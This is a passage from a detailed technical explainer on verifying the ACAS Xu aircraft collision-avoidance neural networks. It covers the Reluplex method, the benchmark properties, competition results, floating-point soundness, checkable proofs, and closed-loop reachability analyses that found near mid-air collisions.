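A table has a finite number of entries, so a computer can check them all. Because ACAS Xu uses the nearest grid point, each entry also determines the advice for the small region around it, if the state estimate is exact. If an entry is wrong, engineers can correct it without changing the others.

Unlike the table, a network has no individual entries to check. Each weight affects the output across much of the input space, so a correction in one place can cause an error somewhere else. When Julian and colleagues removed connections from the large network, the changes in its advice were "sporadic and global". The network also gives answers for the infinitely many inputs between grid points. Training does not constrain those answers directly, so a network can match the table at two neighbouring points and still give bad advice between them.

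Average accuracy can also be misleading. The large network's 2 per cent error rate in the 2018 paper amounts to about 2.4 million of the table's 120 million states. COC is the right advice in most states and is easy to reproduce, so errors are more common where the aircraft needs to turn. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), Boniol, Brunel and colleagues found that five of the published networks matched their tables in only 57 to 70 per cent of the states where a turn is needed.

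Some of these disagreements are harmless, and a few may be improvements, as in the encounter where the network turned earlier. But simulation cannot rule out dangerous disagreements, and *Reluplex* gives this as the reason for trying to prove properties of the networks mathematically.

### HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS

The 45 networks are public, but the ACAS X tables were not public when Julian and Kochenderfer began studying whole encounters. In 2019 they released two simplified systems, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, with code to generate the tables and train the networks. Both are based on early versions of ACAS Xu and ACAS Xa, but their tables are new and far smaller than the real ones.

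| | Published ACAS Xu networks | HorizontalCAS (2019) | VerticalCAS (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisories | COC and 4 turns | COC and 4 turns | COC and 8 vertical advisories |
| Networks | 45 | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs per network | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Hidden layers | 6 of 50 units | 5 of 25 units | 5 of 25 units |
| Size of table | over 2 GB | 40.6 MB | 1.22 GB |
| Size of networks | under 3 MB | 442 KB | 103 KB |
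| Same advice as table | – | 97.9% | 94.9% |

HorizontalCAS has fewer inputs because both aircraft fly at fixed speeds, 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder. It has 40 networks because it uses eight values of τ. The equipment rounds τ down to the nearest of these values. VerticalCAS has one network for each previous advisory, with τ as an input.

The VerticalCAS figures exaggerate the compression. The 1.22 GB table covers 39 vertical rates for the intruder, but the 2019 networks assume that the intruder flies level. The part of the table they replace is only about 32 MB, so the reduction is about 300-fold rather than 12,000-fold.

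Both systems are convenient for research because anyone can change the costs, compute a new table in minutes and train new networks. Botoeva's *2020 Benchmark Proposal* offered VerticalCAS as a test problem for verification software, using networks with layers of 20 units instead of 25. The name "VerticalCAS" therefore refers to a design that several sets of networks share, and a proof about one set does not apply to another.

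The simplifications also limit how far results about these systems apply to real equipment. Christensen and colleagues compared VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS with the published standards. VerticalCAS covers vertical rates up to 6,000 feet per minute, while the ACAS Xa standard goes up to 10,000. HorizontalCAS covers distances up to 56,000 feet, while the ACAS Xu standard covers about 85,000 feet for head-on encounters and allows any speed up to 600 knots. They estimate that covering the full range of ACAS Xu at a similar grid spacing would take about 1.2 billion states for each combination of τ and previous advisory, compared with 53,792 in HorizontalCAS.

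## How are the networks verified, and can the verifier be trusted?

A proof about a neural network has to cover a continuous range of inputs. In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues at Stanford University published *Reluplex*, a program that could do this for the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which were about ten times larger than any that earlier tools had handled. Its runs took about ten days of computing in total, not counting five that never finished. The best tools of 2026 answer the same questions in seconds. However, a verifier is a complicated program that usually works with rounded numbers, so it can wrongly report that a property has been proved.

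### Why 300 units are hard

To prove a property, a verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in the stated range whose output breaks the property. If it shows that none exists, the property holds. For example, to prove that a network never outputs COC for a close, head-on intruder, the verifier searches all close, head-on positions for one where COC has the lowest cost.

This would be easy if the network contained only weighted sums. Each sum is a linear equation, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, quickly decides whether a set of linear equations and inequalities has a solution. The ReLU units make it hard, because each one is either active (passing its input on) or inactive (outputting zero). Once a verifier assumes a state for every unit, the network is linear and the simplex method can check it. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations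 of states, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Most of them cannot occur for any input, but a verifier starts without a list of the ones that can.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a method that was fast on every network would also be fast on thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Their proof builds logic out of ReLU units. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then

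1 − relu(1 − a − b − c)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 when all three are 0. One unit can therefore represent the statement "a or b or c". A network of such units can represent any puzzle that asks whether a list of these statements can all be true together, and puzzles of this kind are a classic hard problem. The proof is about the worst case, though, and a network trained to give flying advice may be much easier than a puzzle designed to be hard.

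General-purpose solvers still performed poorly. The researchers tested five of them on eight simple problems about two of the networks, allowing four hours per problem. Two solvers solved none, two solved two each, and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three. Gurobi was quick when it did not have to split the problem into cases, and otherwise ran out of time. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

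### How Reluplex avoids most of the cases

The simplex method starts with values that may break some of the variables' limits, and corrects one variable at a time while keeping the equations true. Reluplex gives each ReLU unit two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and also allows their values to temporarily break the ReLU relation between them.

*Reluplex* illustrates the method on a network with one input x, two hidden units, relu(x) and relu(−x), and their sum as the output y. (The article describes the output as identical to the input, but that is true only when x is not negative. The network computes the absolute value of x.) Suppose someone claims that y stays below 0.5 for every x between 0 and 1. Reluplex looks for a case where y is at least 0.5:

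1. Every variable starts at 0. That is too low for y, so the program raises y to 0.5.
2. The two units must add up to y, so it raises the output of the first unit to 0.5.
3. The first unit now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, which no ReLU can produce. The program repairs it by raising its input to 0.5.
4. That input is x, so x becomes 0.5, and the input of the second unit becomes −0.5.
5. The second unit has a negative input and an output of 0, as it should. Every condition now holds, so x = 0.5 is a counterexample and the claim is false.

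The program never had to assume which units were active.

The claim that y is at most 1 for every x between 0 and 1 is true. A verifier that lists cases has four to check: both units active, only the first, only the second, or neither. Reluplex can skip all four by tightening bounds. The first unit's input is x, which is never negative, so the unit outputs x. The second unit's input is −x, which is never positive, so that unit outputs 0. Therefore y = x + 0, which is at most 1, so the search for y > 1 ends in a contradiction and the claim is proved.

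If x may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the bounds no longer determine whether either unit is active, and the program may have to split the problem into two branches. In one branch it assumes that the first unit is active, so x is at least 0 and the argument above applies. In the other it assumes that the unit is inactive, so x is at most 0, y = −x, and y is again at most 1. Reluplex splits on a unit only after trying to repair it five times. When a branch ends in a contradiction, the program also identifies which earlier assumption caused it, and can undo several later splits at once.

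Each split narrows the bounds on other units and often settles them too. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. The hardest set of proofs, covering 41 networks, took 1.5 million splits in total, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰.

### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties, which have since become the standard test for verifiers. The table below identifies a single network by its previous advisory and by τ, the number of seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The times are totals for the runs that finished.

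| | Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For a distant and much slower intruder, the cost of COC stays below a fixed limit | All 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2 | For the same intruder, COC is not the advisory with the highest cost | The 36 with a turn as previous advisory | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| 3 | If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is not COC | 42 (all except COC with τ of 60 or more) | All proved | 7.8 hours |
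| 4 | If the intruder is straight ahead and flying away, but more slowly than the ownship, the advice is not COC | The same 42 | All proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | COC, τ = 0 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the advice is COC | COC, τ = 0 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | COC, τ = 100 | Timed out | – |
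| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the advice is COC or weak left | Weak left, τ = 100 | Violated | 11 hours |
| 9 | If the intruder is nearby, the advice is a strong left turn, even after a weak right | Weak right, τ = 5 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10 | If the intruder is far away, the advice is COC | Strong left, τ = 20 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

Counting each network separately, Reluplex checked 171 cases, of which it proved 130, found 36 violated and left 5 undecided.

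The violation of property 8 was a real fault. The network did not match the lookup table it was supposed to reproduce, as simulations had already suggested, and the researchers planned to retrain it. (Later work checked the same properties on the tables themselves.) The 35 violations of property 2 came from a fault in the property. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn advisory they may rank COC last even if the intruder is miles away, and the researchers decided that this was acceptable. A verifier can only check a network against a property as written, and property 2 did not describe the behaviour the researchers wanted.

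The properties are also narrower than their descriptions in words suggest. The formal definitions in *Reluplex* limit property 1 to an intruder more than 55,947 feet away and slower than 60 feet per second, with the ownship flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. These conditions cover about 0.02 per cent of the range of inputs the networks accept. Property 6 covers far more distances and speeds, but only for intruders well off to one side or behind whose heading is within a third of a degree of the exact opposite of the ownship's. Only property 7 covers every distance, angle and speed, which helps to explain why Reluplex could not finish checking it.

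Some of the properties also cover situations in which any turn would come too late. In property 3, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. In property 5, the intruder is at most 400 feet away, already inside the 500 feet that define a near mid-air collision. Proving these properties usefully rules out some absurd advice, but it doesn't show much about whether the network would have turned the aircraft in time. All ten properties are open-loop, and showing that the aircraft avoid each other over a whole flight requires a different kind of proof.

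Katz and colleagues also tested robustness, meaning whether a small change to the inputs can change the advice. They took five arbitrary input points for one network and checked, for several values of δ, whether the advice stays the same as long as no input moves by more than δ. At three of the points, the advice stayed the same for every δ tried, up to 0.1. At the other two, it stayed the same for δ up to 0.025, but Reluplex found a change of at most 0.05 that altered it. Each proof covers only the area around one point. To cover all points at once, a verifier has to compare two copies of the network, which doubles the number of units, and Reluplex managed this only for small networks.

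### Faster methods

A unit whose input could be positive or negative is hard for every verifier to handle, and later tools differ mainly in how they deal with it. The example network shows these differences when x ranges from −1 to 1, because neither unit then has a fixed state. The largest possible output is still 1.

Marabou, the direct successor to Reluplex, also combines linear programming with case splits. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes how Marabou gives each unit a third variable, equal to the output minus the input. This difference is zero when the unit is active, and the output is zero when it is inactive. Splitting on a unit therefore changes limits on existing variables without adding equations, which makes the program faster in practice.

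Interval methods replace the search with simple arithmetic. They carry a lowest and highest possible value for each unit through the network, layer by layer. In the example, each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This range is guaranteed to contain every actual output, but it is too wide to prove that y is at most 1 because the arithmetic treats the two units as independent. In fact, both depend on the same x and can't both be 1. Splitting the input range at x = 0 gives an upper limit of exactly 1 on each side, which proves the bound. ReluVal, an early successor to Reluplex, works this way and keeps its intervals tighter by carrying formulas in the original inputs through the layers where it can. Splitting the input range suits the ACAS Xu networks because they have only five inputs. An image with thousands of pixels would require far too many pieces.

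Star sets describe the possible values of a whole layer together. A star set consists of a centre point, some directions from it, and linear limits on how far the set extends in those directions. A weighted sum turns one star set into another exactly. At a ReLU unit, the verifier can cut the set in two where the input changes sign, which is exact but may produce a huge number of sets. It can instead cover the result with one slightly larger set, which is quicker but may be too loose. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the tool NNV tries the looser method first and uses the exact one if that fails. If a property is false, the exact method can give engineers the complete set of inputs that violate it, which helps them find the cause more than a single counterexample would. Other tools, such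 as PyRAT and CORA, use zonotopes, which are simpler shapes that need less computation.

The most successful tools now use linear bounds. Instead of a number, they put a straight line above and below each unit. For x between −1 and 1, relu(x) never rises above the line (1 + x)/2, and relu(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines gives

(1 + x)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

so y is at most 1, without cutting anything in half. The x cancels because the lines, unlike the intervals, still record how each unit depends on it. In a larger network the lines are rarely this exact. The verifier then splits an input or a unit, computes new lines for each half, and repeats until it has settled every piece, a procedure called branch and bound. α,β-CROWN, the leading tool, also adjusts the slopes of its lines to make the final bound as tight as possible. The calculations are much the same for every piece,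 so a graphics processor can do many at once.

Li, Chen and colleagues also use these bounds in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), to calculate how likely a network's output is to be safe when its inputs contain random noise, as real sensor measurements do. Their program divides the inputs into boxes and uses CROWN to classify each one as safe, unsafe or undecided. The probability of a safe output is guaranteed to be at least the total probability of the safe boxes, and at most one minus the total for the unsafe boxes. The program keeps dividing the undecided boxes until these two limits are close. They tested it on ACAS Xu networks, among others.

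### From days to seconds

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. The 2026 results appear in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). The competition's ACAS Xu set that year has 186 instances, which cover properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. Each tool has 116 seconds per instance, so the whole set fits into six hours.

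Three tools solved every instance: α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck. They agreed that 139 of the properties hold and 47 do not. The results appear to list the instances in order of property and network, since the violations of properties 3 and 4 then fall on exactly the three networks that Katz and colleagues had left out. On this reading, property 1 holds on all 45 networks, including the four on which Reluplex timed out, and property 7 is false. The last six properties show how far the methods have come:

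| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | Vibecheck, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Proved in 5.4 hours | Proved in 5.9 seconds |
| 6 | Proved in 50 hours | Proved in 8.4 seconds |
| 7 | Timed out | Violated, in 1.5 seconds |
| 8 | Violated, in 11 hours | Violated, in 1.3 seconds |
| 9 | Proved in 28 hours | Proved in 4.8 seconds |
| 10 | Proved in 5.5 hours | Proved in 4.6 seconds |

Faster hardware explains part of the difference, because all three winning tools ran on a machine with a graphics processor. But better algorithms must account for much of it, because nnenum, a star-set tool, also proved all 139 true properties on ordinary processors.

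The ACAS Xu set is no longer a hard test. SuperSimple, a basic tool that one of the competition's organisers wrote as a baseline, solved half of it by trying a quick attack and then computing linear bounds without any splitting. Other sets in the competition are harder. On a new set of image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, the best tool solved 38 of 60 instances. Another set contains older problems, some of them from ACAS Xu, in which each network has been rewritten to compute the same function with more units whose state the bounds cannot determine. The rewritten networks are harder to verify, so the time a proof takes depends on how a network is built as well as on what it computes.

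The organisers also introduced a file format for properties that involve several networks, or several copies of one network, as Reluplex's global robustness test did. Two new sets of 50 instances use this format with ACAS Xu networks, and α,β-CROWN was the only tool to solve every instance in both sets.

### What a "proved" result rests on

Katz and colleagues proved that the rules Reluplex follows are sound, meaning that they cannot lead it to report a false property as proved. That proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the program used floating-point numbers, which computers round to a fixed number of digits, because exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. Rounding errors build up over a run, which can involve millions of steps. The program therefore measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and, if it exceeded one millionth, recomputed its equations from the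 original ones. Most runs needed no more than two of these recomputations. Katz and colleagues stated that these precautions increase confidence but do not guarantee soundness.

Rounding also affects the network being verified. Most verifiers reason about an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers, but the network on an aircraft would round every result. Consider a network that computes

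relu(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

In exact arithmetic, the output equals x whenever x is not negative, so a verifier can correctly prove that the output is at least 0.5 for every x between 0.5 and 1. But just above 16,777,216, ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent only even whole numbers. The computer therefore rounds x + 16,777,216 down to 16,777,216 and outputs 0, which violates the property the verifier proved.

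Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, so their rounding errors are usually tiny. These errors can still change the advice in states where two advisories have almost the same cost, and such states are common in ACAS Xu. Isac and colleagues also warn that attackers might deliberately choose weights so that rounding deceives the verifier. One defence is to widen every bound slightly to allow for rounding. According to its developers, PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

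The competition organisers faced the same problem when deciding which tool was right. Until 2026 they accepted a counterexample even if its input fell outside the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it. Under the new rule, the input must satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with one fixed piece of software. If the output breaks the property only to within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earns points, but the organisers do not penalise tools that reported "proved". Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, because their reference software rounds too.

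Ordinary programming errors matter as well. A correct answer in the competition earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools received 1,135 penalties between them. The organisers penalise violations reported without a valid counterexample as well as false proofs. One unfinished tool, Agate, received 955 of the penalties, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug that garbled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, had 94 penalties and α,β-CROWN had one. On the ACAS Xu set, a tool called ACT reported violations of three properties that several other tools proved.

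A wrong "violated" is the less dangerous error, since anyone can check it by running the network on the supposed counterexample. Reluplex may have made this error. The Reluplex paper reports property 2 as violated on 35 of 36 networks and true on one. In the 2026 results, if the instances are in the order they appear to be, the property is true on two of those 36, and at least five tools proved it for each. A misprint or a slight difference in how the two groups wrote down the property could also explain the mismatch.

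A false "proved" is much harder to catch, because the competition detects one only if another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples the inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports "proved" if nothing it finds breaks the property. Its developer describes these results as unsound, but SobolBox reported 115 of the ACAS Xu properties as proved and earned full points because they happened to be true. On a set of image-recognition networks, ACT reported all 200 instances as proved, while the next best tool reported 123. This could be a real advance or a bug. The set's designers had removed nearly all the instances for which they could find counterexamples, so the competition had no good way to tell.

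For this reason, two of the sets contain problems with known answers. One encodes 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, using ReLU units much like those in the NP-completeness proof. Four tools got all 100 right, but SuperSimple incurred 14 penalties. The other set, from the team behind α,β-CROWN, contains properties with counterexamples that the designers made hard to find with the usual search methods. NeuralSAT incurred eight of its penalties on this set, and α,β-CROWN incurred its only one.

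Vibecheck came second overall and had no penalties on any set, although people wrote little of its code. Its developers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding agent, running mostly on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, produce it over two months. The lack of penalties is good evidence that the tool usually works. But researchers considered this kind of testing insufficient for the networks, because a few thousand correct answers cannot rule out a wrong one on the next problem.

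### Proofs that another program can check

Verifiers are so complicated that proving one has no bugs is rarely practical. Instead, the verifier can output a proof of each result for a much simpler program to check. A counterexample is already enough to prove that a property is violated, but to prove that a property holds, the verifier has to record why no branch of its search contains a counterexample.

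In Marabou's version, the proof is a tree with the same splits as the search. At the end of each branch, the linear equations and the limits on the variables contradict one another. A theorem called Farkas' lemma guarantees that there is always a short certificate of this, a list with one multiplier for each equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier and adds up the results. The sum should equal zero, but the limits on the variables force it below zero.

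The proof that y is at most 1 in the example network, for x between 0 and 1, needs only one branch. Call the outputs of the two hidden units f₁ and f₂. The verifier first records two lemmas, which are limits it has deduced along the way: f₁ is at most 1, because x is at most 1, and f₂ is at most 0, because −x is at most 0. It then takes the equation for the output, with a multiplier of 1:

f₁ + f₂ − y = 0

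If y were greater than 1, the left-hand side would be less than 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, which contradicts the equation. The checker only has to confirm that each lemma follows and redo the sum, regardless of how the verifier found the lemmas or the multiplier.

For the ACAS Xu networks, these proofs are very long, with an average of about 302,000 lists of multipliers, because Marabou records every lemma in case it is needed. Isac and colleagues shortened the proofs in two steps. Their program first traces back from each contradiction to find the lemmas it depends on, and deletes the others. It then removes lemmas that the contradiction still holds without. For example, if the limits add up to −2 and any negative total is a contradiction, the program can drop a lemma that contributed only −1.

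Together these steps cut the average ACAS Xu proof by 82 per cent, to about 53,000 lists, and the time to check it from 66 seconds to 8. Verification itself took about 11 per cent longer. Smaller proofs also allowed Marabou to finish more often. The researchers ran properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, with five hours and 16 GB of memory for each of the 180 cases:

| Version | Proved | Violated | Out of time | Out of memory |
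|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lemmas kept | 82 | 41 | 0 | 57 |
| Unused lemmas deleted | 107 | 44 | 29 | 0 |
| Unused and dispensable lemmas deleted | 104 | 44 | 21 | 11 |

In one case, some versions ran out of memory and others produced a proof that failed the check. Isac and colleagues suspect that rounding errors made Marabou unstable on that problem. Without a checker, the result would have counted as "proved". However, these experiments used Marabou's own checker, and a separately written one would provide stronger evidence.

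Producing checkable proofs still takes a lot of computing time. The best version of Marabou in these tests left 29 of the 180 cases unsolved after five hours, while the fastest tools in the competition solved every case within two minutes but did not have to supply proofs. The competition's organisers aim to require proofs from every tool in the long term. Until then, the most practical safeguard for a network like those of ACAS Xu is probably to run several independently written verifiers and investigate every disagreement. Neither approach accounts for differences between the ideal network and the one that runs on the aircraft. The network that outputs 0 where it should output at least 0.5 would still have passed verification with a checked proof, because the proof would have assumed exact arithmetic.

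## Do verified networks avoid collisions?

Verified networks do not always avoid collisions. The best verifiers can now prove or disprove all ten open-loop properties of the ACAS Xu networks, but in 2022 Bak and Tran found encounters in which the same networks steer an aircraft into a near mid-air collision (NMAC), even with perfect sensors and an intruder flying in a straight line. The successful closed-loop proofs cover simpler systems or narrow ranges of conditions.

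### Why single decisions are not enough

A controller that alternates between opposite advisories can satisfy an open-loop property every second and still have an NMAC. Suppose an unmanned aircraft is flying at 200 feet per second towards an intruder that is a minute away, and its network switches between a weak left and a weak right turn every second. Either turn would avoid the intruder if held, but alternating between them only swings the aircraft's heading between 0 and 1.5 degrees. After 60 seconds the aircraft has flown 12,000 feet forwards and about 160 feet sideways, too little to avoid an NMAC. If it had held the left turn for the full minute, it would be about 7,600 feet to the side.

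The network's advice changes how the aircraft flies, and the new positions feed into the network's next inputs. A proof about this closed loop therefore needs both a model of how the two aircraft move and a way to bound the network's outputs.

### Following cells through an encounter

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, combined the two. The method has four steps:

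1. Divide all possible encounters into small cells, each covering a range of positions and speeds.
2. For each cell, use a neural network verifier to find every advisory that the network could give somewhere inside it.
3. Assume that the network could give any of these advisories anywhere in the cell, and calculate where the aircraft could be one second later.
4. Mark every cell that overlaps this region as reachable, and repeat from there.

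The calculation starts from every cell where an encounter could begin. If it reaches an NMAC cell, the proof fails. If the set of reachable cells stops changing and contains no NMAC, the aircraft is safe for all time, because another step would only produce the same cells.

For example, take a cell in which a level intruder is 100 to 110 feet above the ownship, and the ownship is climbing at 0 to 2 feet per second. If the advice is to descend and the pilot accelerates downwards at 12.2 feet per second squared, the intruder will be 104.1 to 116.1 feet above after one second. If all cells are 10 feet tall, that range overlaps two of them, 100 to 110 feet and 110 to 120 feet. If the network could also output COC somewhere in the original cell, the ownship may instead accelerate up or down at up to 3 feet per second squared. The intruder could then be 96.5 to 111.5 feet above, which adds the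 cell from 90 to 100 feet. The next step must allow for the intruder being anywhere in these three cells.

The method therefore overestimates where the aircraft can go. If it finds no reachable NMAC, the real network is safe under the same assumptions. If it does find one, the danger may be real or may result only from the overestimate. Smaller cells reduce the overestimate but take more computing time.

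### What the 2019 proofs covered

Later that year, Julian and Kochenderfer applied the method to VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, their simplified versions of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu. They used 653,600 cells for VerticalCAS, making the cells smallest where the aircraft are close in altitude. The verifier ReluVal took 5.5 processor-hours to compute which advisories were possible in each cell.

They assumed that the intruder flies level, that the measurements are exact and that the pilot responds at once. They also had to assume a narrower range of accelerations than the model behind the table allows, because a reachability proof, unlike the optimiser, cannot accept even a small probability of an NMAC. To see how much variation the proof could tolerate, they let the ownship's acceleration differ from its expected value by up to δ:

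| δ (feet per second squared) | Guaranteed vertical separation when τ reaches 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 feet | Proved safe |
| 2 | 215 feet | Proved safe |
| 4 | 113 feet | Proved safe |
| 5 | 101 feet | Proved safe |
| 6 | 12 feet | Not proved |

With δ at 5, a pilot told to climb may accelerate at any rate from 7.2 to 17.2 feet per second squared, and the proof still holds by a margin of one foot. The proof also covers an intruder that stays alongside the ownship indefinitely, because the set of reachable cells eventually stops changing. With δ at 0, this happens 29 seconds after τ reaches 0.

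Allowing the pilot up to three seconds to respond invalidated the proof. If the intruder is just above, the network advises a descent. But the pilot may still be following an older advisory to climb and pass through the intruder's altitude, after which the network reverses its advice. This can happen repeatedly. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the proof by adding a hand-written rule that blocks a second reversal, so the proof applies to the networks combined with that rule. ACAS X engineers had dealt with repeated reversals similarly, with an infinite penalty.

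The proof for HorizontalCAS took far more computing, with 74 million cells and 227 processor-hours. It shows that the networks keep the aircraft at least 1,046 feet apart if the intruder, which is slightly slower than the ownship, flies straight and the ownship turns at exactly the expected rates. The proof also worked when the system ignored the intruder until about 24 seconds before it would come within 2,000 feet of the ownship, but failed at 20 seconds. Handling intruders this late matters when avoiding one aircraft brings the ownship closer to another.

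The horizontal proof was more fragile than the vertical one, because even a slight variation in turn rates made a near midair collision reachable. Julian and Kochenderfer reduced the penalty for alerts, computed a new table and trained new networks on it. They could prove these networks safe for variations of up to 0.2 degrees per second, but the networks also alerted more often.

Two other extensions failed. When the researchers allowed errors of up to 5 per cent in the intruder's position, the verifier took about a hundred times as long. In many cells the networks could then advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, whatever the previous advisory, and the method could not rule out endless alternation between the two, as in the example of the aircraft that flies straight on. The researchers also could not prove safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed, because the overestimates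 let the intruder get closer than it really could. An intruder as fast and agile as the ownship could in any case chase it into an NMAC.

Some of these failures arise because the analysis counts any possible NMAC as a failure, however unlikely. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) instead sought guarantees about the probability of an unsafe outcome, using VerticalCAS networks.

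### A prototype for small drones

HorizontalCAS has its own small table, so it was unclear whether the method would work on networks trained from a real ACAS X prototype. In 2020, Irfan, Julian and colleagues tested it on an early horizontal table for ACAS sXu with 121 million states, in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*. They trained 50 networks, which gave the same advice as the table in 94.4 per cent of states.

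They first used Marabou to compare the networks' individual decisions with the table's. They grouped neighbouring table points with the same advisory into boxes, left out the boundaries between different advisories, and checked whether the network gave that advisory throughout each box. In a random sample of about 1 per cent of the boxes, the median network agreed with the table in 99.7 per cent of the volume tested, but one network agreed in only 67 per cent.

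The closed-loop analysis nevertheless proved the networks safe at one pair of speeds, 186 feet per second for the ownship and 142 for the intruder. A first attempt with 6.9 million cells was inconclusive, but a finer grid of 34.6 million cells succeeded. So a network can disagree with its table in places without causing a collision, although passing every open-loop test doesn't guarantee that it will avoid one.

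The researchers ran the same analysis on the table. These are the horizontal separations it could guarantee, where anything below 500 feet means that the proof failed:

| Variation in turn rates (degrees per second) | Table | Networks | Table, same altitude throughout | Networks, same altitude throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 781 feet | 1,000 feet | 2,756 feet | 2,601 feet |
| 0.1 | 410 feet | 819 feet | 1,789 feet | 2,545 feet |
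| 0.2 | 280 feet | 475 feet | 1,778 feet | 2,438 feet |
| 0.3 | – | – | 541 feet | 993 feet |
| 0.5 | – | – | 460 feet | 820 feet |

The networks could be proved safe whenever the table could, and in some cases when it couldn't. Irfan and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks do not make the system less safe. But the figures are lower limits from a conservative method, so they do not show that the networks keep aircraft further apart than the table. The first two columns of separations cover the harder case, in which intruders may start above or below the ownship. In that case, neither version could be proved safe once turn rates varied by 0.2 degrees per second, a small error for a real aircraft.

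### Ten encounters with the ACAS Xu networks

In both horizontal proofs, the intruder was slower than the ownship. The published ACAS Xu networks accept a wide range of speeds for each aircraft, which adds two dimensions to the problem. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues dealt with this by choosing ten encounters, each with fixed speeds and headings. The aircraft are on or near a collision course in each encounter, such as head-on or with one overtaking the other. Both are at the same altitude, so only the five networks for τ = 0 are needed. The ownship may start anywhere in a rectangle 10,000 feet wide and 400 feet long.

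The researchers compared two tools, NNV and nnenum, which both follow star sets forwards in time. When a set of states could lead to more than one advisory, the tools split it and track each part with its own advisory. Otherwise, they would have to combine every set with every advisory, and ten steps in the researchers' example would produce 781,250 sets of aircraft positions instead of 512.

Both tools proved all ten encounters safe. NNV took about 39 hours per encounter and nnenum took 172 seconds. nnenum is faster partly because it simulates flights within each set and approximates the motion around them with linear equations, while NNV computes bounds on the nonlinear equations. The approximation is less rigorous unless nnenum also bounds its error. Earlier work using intervals had verified only 75 per cent of the starting area in the seven encounters where the intruder approaches from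 the side.

The tools disagreed about the path in two encounters. When an intruder overtook from directly behind, the ownship's sideways position differed between the tools by an average of 243 feet over 1,000 simulations in each, and by about 1,100 feet at most. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suspect the cause is small differences in how the tools calculate the motion. A tiny numerical difference can change the advisory at one step, and the paths then diverge. Both paths were safe here, but a proof about one tool's model of the aircraft may not hold for another's.

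The ten encounters were not meant to cover every situation. They assume that the networks give advice every two seconds, whereas ACAS Xu does so every second. In all ten, the intruder is at most three times as fast as the ownship, a limit that turned out to matter.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran set out to cover every starting position and the full range of speeds in the networks' training data. They worked backwards from collisions, because most encounters never come close to one and following them all forwards would waste a great deal of computing.

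They divided all possible NMACs into 1.27 million pieces. Each piece covers a small range of positions, headings and speeds, with one previous advisory, and the aircraft are either at the same altitude throughout or converging vertically. For each piece, their program does the following:

1. It runs the equations of motion backwards for one second, assuming that the ownship was following the last advisory. This gives exactly the states that lead to the piece.
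2. It rounds these states to points on a grid and runs the networks on each point.
3. It discards the points where the networks would have given different advice, because the aircraft could not have come that way.
4. It repeats the process from the states that remain.

If no states remain, no path leads to that collision. But if the search reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the range of the networks, it has found a complete path from the start of an encounter to an NMAC.

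Rounding makes this practical because the program only has to run each network on a finite number of points. It needs no neural network verifier and works for networks of any size or type. But a proof of safety applies only to a system that rounds its inputs the same way before running the network. When the program finds a collision, it can test the original system by replaying the encounter without rounding. If the collision disappears, the program makes the grid finer and searches again. Bak and Tran proved that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original one.

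Their assumptions favoured the networks. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship begins each turn immediately and flies it exactly. The program still found collisions in the original networks, usually within a minute. Bak and Tran describe four:

| Ownship speed | Intruder speed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
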